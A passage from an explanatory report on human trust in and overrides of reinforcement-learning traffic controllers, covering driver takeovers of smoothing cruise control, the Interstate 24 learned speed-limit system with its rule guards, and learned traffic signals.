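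The researchers had also told the cooperative group that their car could communicate with other vehicles, which alone may have raised trust, so the study can't fully separate the effect of gentler driving. Drivers kept cruise control on 97% of the time in one group and 98% in the other, but this is weak evidence of their willingness to use it, because everyone had been told to keep it on whenever possible.

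The displays had little chance to help, because there was only one other car on the road and drivers could see it for themselves. A smoothing controller reacts to traffic that the driver can't see, so a display for one could tell the driver something new. The published results also include a statement that nobody with the video display disengaged the system manually, which is hard to reconcile with the rest because it would normally suggest that the display made a difference.

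Drivers at least showed little sign of distraction. Those with the two more detailed displays looked at them about 2% of the time, and no glance lasted longer than 0.73 seconds.

#### What the Delft experiment leaves open

Avgousti measured trust and counted button presses only for the final ride, when everyone had explanations. The experiment can therefore compare the two ways of explaining with each other, but not with giving no explanation. Even that comparison is imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in button presses runs from 2 fewer with spoken explanations to 4 more, and the average was only about seven presses.

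Of the 36 participants, 32 ranked the final ride as the most comfortable. But they had already had two rides to get used to the car, and the fixed order makes it impossible to separate the effect of practice from that of the explanations.

The 17 people who liked the buttons reported more trust, perhaps because having some control is reassuring. People who are at ease with automation may also just like everything about it. Participants who had said beforehand that they were comfortable with automation did report more trust and press the buttons less.

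### Most drivers don't understand ordinary cruise control either

A survey about ordinary ACC suggests that people who understand a system better do not trust it more, which is evidence against opacity being the main cause of takeovers. Between April 2020 and January 2021, DeGuzman and Donmez, in *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 102 people who owned a car with driver assistance and 262 who had never used it. Respondents judged 51 statements about ACC and rated their confidence in each answer.

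On the questions that had the same answer for every car, owners scored 55.7% and non-owners 53.3%, which was not a significant difference. Both scores were close to the 50% that someone would get by answering "I don't know" every time. Owners nevertheless trusted adaptive cruise control more, and they were more inclined to say that it could do something, whether or not it could.

Non-owners who knew more about ACC trusted it less (a correlation of −0.29), while knowledge and trust were unrelated among owners. The survey can't show causation, and it measured use on the road only by asking owners how often they used the system. But it does show that people can buy and trust a cruise controller they barely understand. One likely reason is that ordinary ACC usually does what a driver expects, following the car ahead at a steady distance. A smoothing controller departs from that steady distance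 several times in a congested commute, so drivers may need more explanation than they do with ACC.

#### More trust without more accuracy

An explanation can also keep a controller on for the wrong reasons. DeGuzman and Donmez cite a simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) in which some drivers received training that played down an automated system's limitations. Compared with drivers whose training stressed the limitations, they trusted the system more, watched the road less, and took longer to take over when a stationary vehicle blocked the way. The misleading training might well look better if it were judged only by how long people leave a system on.

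Better understanding should lead to more takeovers in some situations. Hungund, McDonough and colleagues (2024) gave 65 people different amounts of training on adaptive cruise control (ACC) and had them drive in simulators for *Identifying Outcome Measures to Evaluate Drivers' Knowledge of Vehicle Automation*. Drivers needed to take control in fog or behind a vehicle straddling two lanes, but ACC could cope with roadworks on the opposite side. A driver who takes over only in fog understands ACC better than one who takes over only at the roadworks, even though each has taken over once.

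The researchers then looked for measures of how much each driver knew about adaptive cruise control (ACC). Where drivers looked was among the most useful, while steering and speed were useful mainly when drivers had to take over. Hungund and colleagues also warn that drivers who know more may use automation in more difficult conditions, which could cancel out some of the safety benefit. Drivers would then be using automation more, but not because they had become more careful.

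#### When the driver simply wants to go faster

Many takeovers come from preference rather than confusion. A driver may understand why the car is doing 35 and still want to do 45. More than half of the Porsche drivers' interventions described earlier were matters of preference, mostly about speed.

### Algorithm aversion and the freedom to adjust

Psychologists have found that, outside cars, people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than a person does. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency algorithm aversion in 2015. A driver who switches off a smoothing controller for good after one pointless slowdown may be doing the same thing.

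The same researchers reported a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). In forecasting tasks with money at stake, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and being allowed to make larger changes made little further difference. This gave participants some control over the result without helping them understand how the algorithm worked.

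The equivalent in a car would be to let drivers adjust the controller slightly instead of making them switch it off. The haptic pedal offers something similar, because the driver can push through its guidance. But unlike a small change to a single forecast, a small change in speed has an effect that grows over time. If traffic averages 30 miles per hour and the driver sets the car to 33, the car gains 160 metres in two minutes. That uses up almost any gap, and from then on the car has to brake with everyone else. The wave on the ring road came back for the same reason when the controlled car's target speed was slightly higher than the speed of the traffic.

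Letting drivers choose the maximum gap would probably do less harm. A driver who picks 60 metres instead of 120 still travels at the average speed of the traffic most of the time, and the car can absorb the shorter waves. It is unknown whether this choice would satisfy a driver who wants to go faster.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have varied how interpretable an RL traffic controller was and measured how long drivers left it on. Paleja and colleagues compared readable and unreadable policies, but their participants only did calculations. Hasan and colleagues tested learned policies with people in a simulator, but the policies only gave advice and differed in several ways.

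A useful experiment would keep the driving policy fixed, because drivers might otherwise be reacting to differences in how a neural network and a decision tree drive. Each time the car slowed for a distant queue, a third of drivers would see no message, a third would see "adjusting speed", and a third would see the reason and the age of the data, such as "queue half a mile ahead, reported three minutes ago". The middle group is necessary because any message might reassure people, regardless of its content.

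The researchers would count takeovers separately for queues that were still there and queues that had already cleared. If giving drivers a reason helps them understand the controller, they should take over less often when the queue is still there, but still press the accelerator to take over when they can see that it has cleared. If takeovers fall equally in both cases, the reason has only made drivers trust the controller more.

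## Learned speed limits and signals in traffic control centres

An operator in a traffic control centre can overrule a controller for a whole road. The best-documented learned controller of this kind sets the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, including the stretch used for the 2022 car test. The Tennessee Department of Transportation switched on overhead speed limit signs there in June 2023. The signs followed a hand-written algorithm until 8 March 2024, when an RL policy from Vanderbilt University replaced it.

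The signs hang from 67 gantries about half a mile apart, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound. They show the same legally enforceable limit in every lane to roughly 160,000 vehicles a day.

### Five numbers in, one speed limit out

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, describe a system in which each gantry has its own agent, a controller that chooses one speed limit. All the agents use the same neural network. Every 30 seconds they choose in turn, starting with the one furthest along the road. Each agent receives five numbers:

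- the average traffic speed at its own radar sensor, and the occupancy, which measures how densely vehicles fill the road there
- the same two readings for the next gantry back up the road
- the limit that the next gantry ahead is about to post

The agent then picks a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. It has no direct information about a queue two miles ahead, but the agents at gantries closer to the queue choose first, and their lower limits pass back from one agent to the next.

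The reward has three weighted parts:

reward = w₁ × adaptability + w₂ × safety + w₃ × mobility

The adaptability term penalises high limits in congested traffic. The safety term favours limits that step down smoothly before the end of a queue, and the mobility term favours high limits when the road is clear.

The researchers trained eight agents on a simulated seven-mile stretch where a busy ramp joined the highway. In the first hour, enough traffic arrived to form a queue, and in the second hour they halved the flow so the queue could clear. They assumed only 5% of drivers would obey the signs. The signs affect more than 5% of cars, because a car that obeys also holds up the cars behind it.

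The team tested the policy in simulation with 34 agents, then used it on the road without retraining it. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* reports that the real sensor readings differed more from the simulated ones than they varied from day to day.

### Rules the policy can't break

A trained policy can still choose limits that break the rules for road signs. Government Technology's *Study Uses AI to Set Speed Limits on Tennessee Freeway* notes that the system sometimes makes suggestions that would be illegal. The software therefore enforces four rules:

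| Rule | How the software enforces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits may fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next | A mask removes forbidden choices before the policy picks | If the next sign shows 40, the agent can pick only 30, 40 or 50 |
| Limits must stay close to the actual traffic speed | A guard changes some choices of 30 and 70 | The policy picks 70 in dense traffic moving at 42; the sign shows 50 |
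| No limit may exceed the maximum for that section | A guard lowers it | The policy picks 70 where the maximum is 55; the sign shows 55 |
| No single sign may show more than both its neighbours | A guard lowers it to the higher neighbour | 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50 |

The mask removes forbidden speed limits before the policy chooses one, whereas the guards replace a limit the policy has already chosen.

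The rule about matching traffic speed has the largest effect on what the system can achieve. When the policy picks 30, the guard calculates

posted limit = lower of (next limit ahead + 10) and (traffic speed rounded up to the next 10)

and keeps the result between 30 and 70. Suppose traffic is moving at 57 and the next sign shows 70. The guard raises the limit from 30 to 60. If the next sign shows 30, the limit becomes 40, so drivers still get a warning.

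The control centre required this rule so that staff could easily explain the limits to drivers. In NewsChannel 5's *Electronic signs go live on I-24 SMART corridor*, a member of the project team explained that the limits adjust to the speeds drivers are going. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule prevents "more exotic wave dissipation designs". The control centre therefore gave up some potential smoothing in advance, much as a car designer might shorten the gap so that drivers leave the controller on.

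*Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) uses a model to estimate that speed limits could have removed 58.5% of the delay on a 5.6-kilometre stretch of the same road over eight congested days, saving each vehicle between half a minute and two minutes. The estimate doesn't show how much of this saving the matching rule prevents.

### What the 98% measures

Zhang and colleagues report that the policy operates "up to 98% of the time" and that the guards override it the rest of the time. They analysed 34 million decisions from the first six months. The table shows the share of decisions in which the policy's choice went straight to the sign.

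| Direction and time | All gantries | Gantries with a 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, morning peak | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 84.4% | 86.5% |

Leaving out the gantries with lower maximums is reasonable. The network has no information about a section's maximum of 55, so it picks 70 whenever the road is clear, and the guard corrects it every time. These corrections make up most of the difference between the columns and are not evidence of a fault in how the policy interprets traffic.

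Including the whole day is more misleading, because at night the right limit is nearly always 70 mph and the guards have little to correct. In the eastbound peak, the guards changed 13.5% of decisions even at the 70 mph gantries. Most of those changes came from the rule about matching traffic speed.

The figures for running without intervention also include decisions that the mask changed. If the network would have picked 70 but the mask left only 30, 40 and 50, its choice of 50 still counts as the policy's own. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the mask changed a decision.

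The 98% shows that the policy rarely conflicts with the guards, which is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't show whether the limits were good or whether anybody trusts the policy. A policy that posted 50 everywhere at all times would score 100%, because the matching guard acts only on choices of 30 and 70, and a row of identical limits breaks none of the other rules.

### The missing count of staff overrides

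Measuring the staff's trust would require a record of how often people at the control centre replaced a limit, and why. Neither paper on the deployment gives that count, and no later publication appears to. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reports 70 million decisions and "98% effectiveness, with minimal need for intervention", but the 98% seems to be the guard figure again, and the 70 million is just the number of decisions 67 gantries produce in a year at two a minute each.

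By the same arithmetic, the gantries should have produced about 35.5 million decisions in the first six months, roughly 4% more than the data set contains. Staff may have controlled some signs by hand during the missing periods, but outages, maintenance or lost records could explain the gap just as well.

*SAILing CAVs* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) says that either an algorithm or a human operator could set speed limits under the earlier system. With the learned policy, operators can set a lower maximum during roadworks or other special events. The software applies that maximum through a guard, so the statistics could count a person's decision as an automatic correction.

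The control centre's software checks the speed limits against the rules once more and posts them without staff approving each one. At 134 decisions a minute, nobody could review them individually. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), the same decision support system also recommends actions to control centre staff, including sharing information with travellers and supporting lane control. An acceptance rate would be easy to calculate for advice that a person has to act on.

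There is some evidence that staff rely on the policy's output as information. Some treat an unexpected drop in the limits as a sign of a crash and check the nearest camera. Zhang and colleagues compared response times to unusual congestion from January to June 2024, including a period when the policy ran on live data without controlling the signs. The policy reacted in less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the hand-written algorithm. The control centre's records began more than nine minutes after the congestion did, although an operator may know about a crash before recording it. The researchers also identified the start of each event from the same radar data that the policy uses, which favours the policy.

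### Whether the signs deserve to be left alone

An operator has good reason to leave the signs alone if they warn drivers correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested the signs' warnings with camera data from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. They used the recorded speeds to calculate the journeys of virtual cars. If a virtual car fell below 30 miles per hour between two gantries, the sign before that stretch should have shown 30 as the car passed.

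The learned policy gave this warning in 88.6% of cases and the hand-written algorithm in 74.4%. The test is strict, because a sign showing 40 or 50 before a queue counts as a missed warning. The learned policy's success rate rose to 94.0% when the researchers gave it better data, using camera speeds instead of radar averages. When the learned policy posted 30, the car stayed above 40 all the way to the next gantry only 1.6% of the time.

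The crash figures are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compared the year before the signs went live with the year after, separating crashes by whether the nearest sign was showing a reduced limit, or would have been:

| State of the nearest sign | Crashes per month, before | Crashes per month, after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 (−14%) |
| Maximum limit | 23.6 | 26.5 (+12%) |

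The 26% reduction in the paper's abstract appears to be the 14% fall and the 12% rise added together. Total crashes rose slightly, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6%. The learned policy controlled the signs for only about three and a half months of the second year, so most of the evidence concerns its predecessor.

Gu and Han's evaluation for the state, *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (2025), found smaller effects than the analysis by Zhang and colleagues. Secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier one, fell by 13.8%, compared with 50% in Zhang's analysis. Suspected serious-injury crashes fell by 18.1%, a figure that the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026) wrongly gives for all crashes. Gu and Han warn that the differences between the state's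 crash databases are not fully known.

This gain in safety may have made journeys longer. After the signs went live, peak congestion started 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer, which Gu and Han think is probably due to the system's cautious settings. More traffic could also explain it, since westbound mileage rose by 10.3%. The average westbound peak journey took 29.7 minutes in the year before the signs, 32.5 in the first year with them and 31.4 in the next, when the learned policy was in place.

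### Whether drivers obey

Drivers can override a speed limit sign only by ignoring it. Gu and Han measured compliance at peak hours between September 2023 and April 2024, mostly before the learned policy took over. They compared each lane's average speed with the posted limit every 30 seconds and apparently counted the lane as compliant if that average was no more than 5 miles per hour over the limit.

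Compliance was lowest in the fast lane, typically above 80% in one of the two middle lanes, and close to complete in the slow lane. Westbound drivers heading into Nashville in the morning complied less than eastbound drivers going home. Gu and Han suggest this is because people are in more of a hurry to get to work.

Compliance can be high even when drivers aren't responding to the signs. A driver stuck in a queue at 15 miles per hour complies with a limit of 30 because they can't go any faster. The limits also follow traffic speeds, so if cars are doing 47 and the sign changes to 50 in response, every driver complies without changing speed.

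Obeying the limit matters most just before a queue, where the limit is lower than the traffic speed. *A Middle Way to Traffic Enlightenment*, by Nice, Gunter and colleagues, describes such a case from August 2023, also under the hand-written algorithm. The signs showed 50 and then 40 miles per hour while traffic continued at about 75. About a minute later, traffic had slowed to below 10. Across the whole morning, 23.9% of the speeds measured by radar were more than 10 miles per hour above the limit.

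Drivers seem to follow one another's example in obeying variable speed limits. In focus groups run for Florida's transport department (FDOT) about variable limits on Interstate 4 in Orlando, drivers said their compliance depended more on whether others obeyed. Missouri's department (MoDOT) found that drivers and police were widely dissatisfied with a system it had installed in St Louis in 2008, partly because of poor compliance. Gu and Han recommend police or automated enforcement during congestion, and fear that commuters will otherwise get used to ignoring the signs.

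### Cars that follow the signs automatically

A car whose cruise control follows the posted limit could offset some of this disobedience, because the cars behind have to slow down too. In *SAILing CAVs*, the researchers fitted a Toyota RAV4 with less than $500 of equipment that fetched the limit over a mobile phone connection and set the car's speed to match. A person drove a second car ahead of it in the same lane, matching the speed of the surrounding traffic.

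The RAV4's speed varied 10% to 25% less than the other car's, and the two cars' journey times were nearly identical. But nearby drivers were frustrated when the RAV4 went much slower than they did, even though they were speeding towards stopped traffic. The researchers struggled to keep to the limit when other cars were going more than 10 metres per second (22 miles per hour) faster.

For *A Middle Way to Traffic Enlightenment*, the team changed the controller because it expected owners to turn on only a car that was socially acceptable to drive. The new target speed was

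target = higher of (posted limit) and (speed of faster traffic nearby − offset)

up to a maximum that the driver chose. The car measured the nearby traffic with its own radar, because even a minute's delay in roadside data made the estimated traffic speed much less accurate.

The driver could choose an offset of 2, 4 or 6 metres per second. The people driving the two test cars found the default of 4 too slow and mostly chose 2. If the limit is 40 miles per hour and traffic is doing 75, the default gives a target speed of 66. An offset of 2 gives a target of about 70, so a car that is supposed to follow the signs would exceed the limit by about 30 miles per hour.

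The controller still helps when the difference in speeds is small. If many cars had it, each would go slightly slower than the ones ahead, so traffic would gradually approach the limit. In the test, the cars spent 59.4% of the time keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The paper gives contradictory figures for how much of the remaining time they spent following the limit or exceeding it. These were short tests with instructed drivers, so they don't show how often ordinary owners would leave the controller on. Vanderbilt University's *PFI-TT* project, which runs until February 2027, aims to document this kind of speed selection well enough for manufacturers to adopt it.

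### Traffic lights

RL research on traffic lights reports large gains, mostly in simulation. Studies usually compare RL with actuated control, which uses sensors to adjust the length of green phases to the vehicles waiting. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 34.4% less delay than actuated control at one simulated junction and calls the method suitable for real-world deployment. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) found 11% to 32% less delay, depending on the movement through the junction, but is more cautious about real-world readiness.

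Many studies simplify the traffic signals they control. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that earlier work almost always limited the number of phases or fixed their order or length, leaving reinforcement learning largely untested on realistic, coordinated signals. A standard American controller handles eight phases in two parallel sequences, with a barrier that prevents the main road and the side road from having green together. A policy that learned to choose freely among four simple phases can't be connected to such a controller without redesign.

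Unusual traffic is another obstacle. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) says that controllers must cope with demand they were not trained on, which a road closure might cause, and should not need training from scratch for every new road network. *Sim2Signal* (2026) provides benchmarks for the gap between simulation and real streets.

Researchers compiled these obstacles, but the engineer responsible for a junction may have different priorities. That engineer has to know who is liable if a learned policy contributes to a crash, how to explain a long red light to residents, and what the lights will do if the policy or a sensor fails. Readable formulas extracted from learned signal policies could help the engineer explain the red light, but they would not settle liability or provide a fallback.

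Simulations don't record how often engineers accept or override a learned signal plan. Cities that have tried learned signals may have such records, and a useful pilot would publish them along with the traffic delays. It would also count manual overrides separately from automatic fallbacks, because the fallbacks, like the guard figures on Interstate 24, don't measure trust.

Drivers on a highway can ignore a speed limit that seems wrong, but nearly everyone stops at a red light. A bad signal policy therefore affects everyone at the junction until someone notices, which is a good reason for engineers to be more cautious about learned signals than about learned speed limits.

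### How the operator's position differs from the driver's

The driver of a smoothing car, who can turn the controller off, also has to wait behind the long gap it leaves. A traffic operator loses no time when the limit falls to 30, but risks complaints, or blame if a sign is wrong before a crash. This probably makes operators more patient than drivers with a slow controller, but less tolerant of one that makes visible mistakes.

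Operators also have more time to decide than drivers, who have a few seconds after a gap opens before another car moves in. On Interstate 24, automatic checks deal with each limit within its 30-second cycle, so staff can watch for a pattern over several minutes. Staff also judge the software before it controls traffic. Each new version runs on live data for about a month without affecting the signs, then must pass a checklist of expected behaviour at the control centre. By December 2024, 16 releases had gone through this process. A count of live overrides would therefore miss much of the staff's acceptance or rejection of the software, which happens before launch.

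The control centre's decisions are also easier to audit. Its logs record the measured speeds and posted limits every 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues have published the algorithm with data from one morning peak, so an outsider can recalculate each limit and see whether the policy or a guard produced it. The neural network is still hard to interpret, and the researchers suggest extracting a simpler version in future work. A control centre could also ask its staff to enter a reason whenever they change a limit by hand, as the Porsche drivers did in their voice notes.
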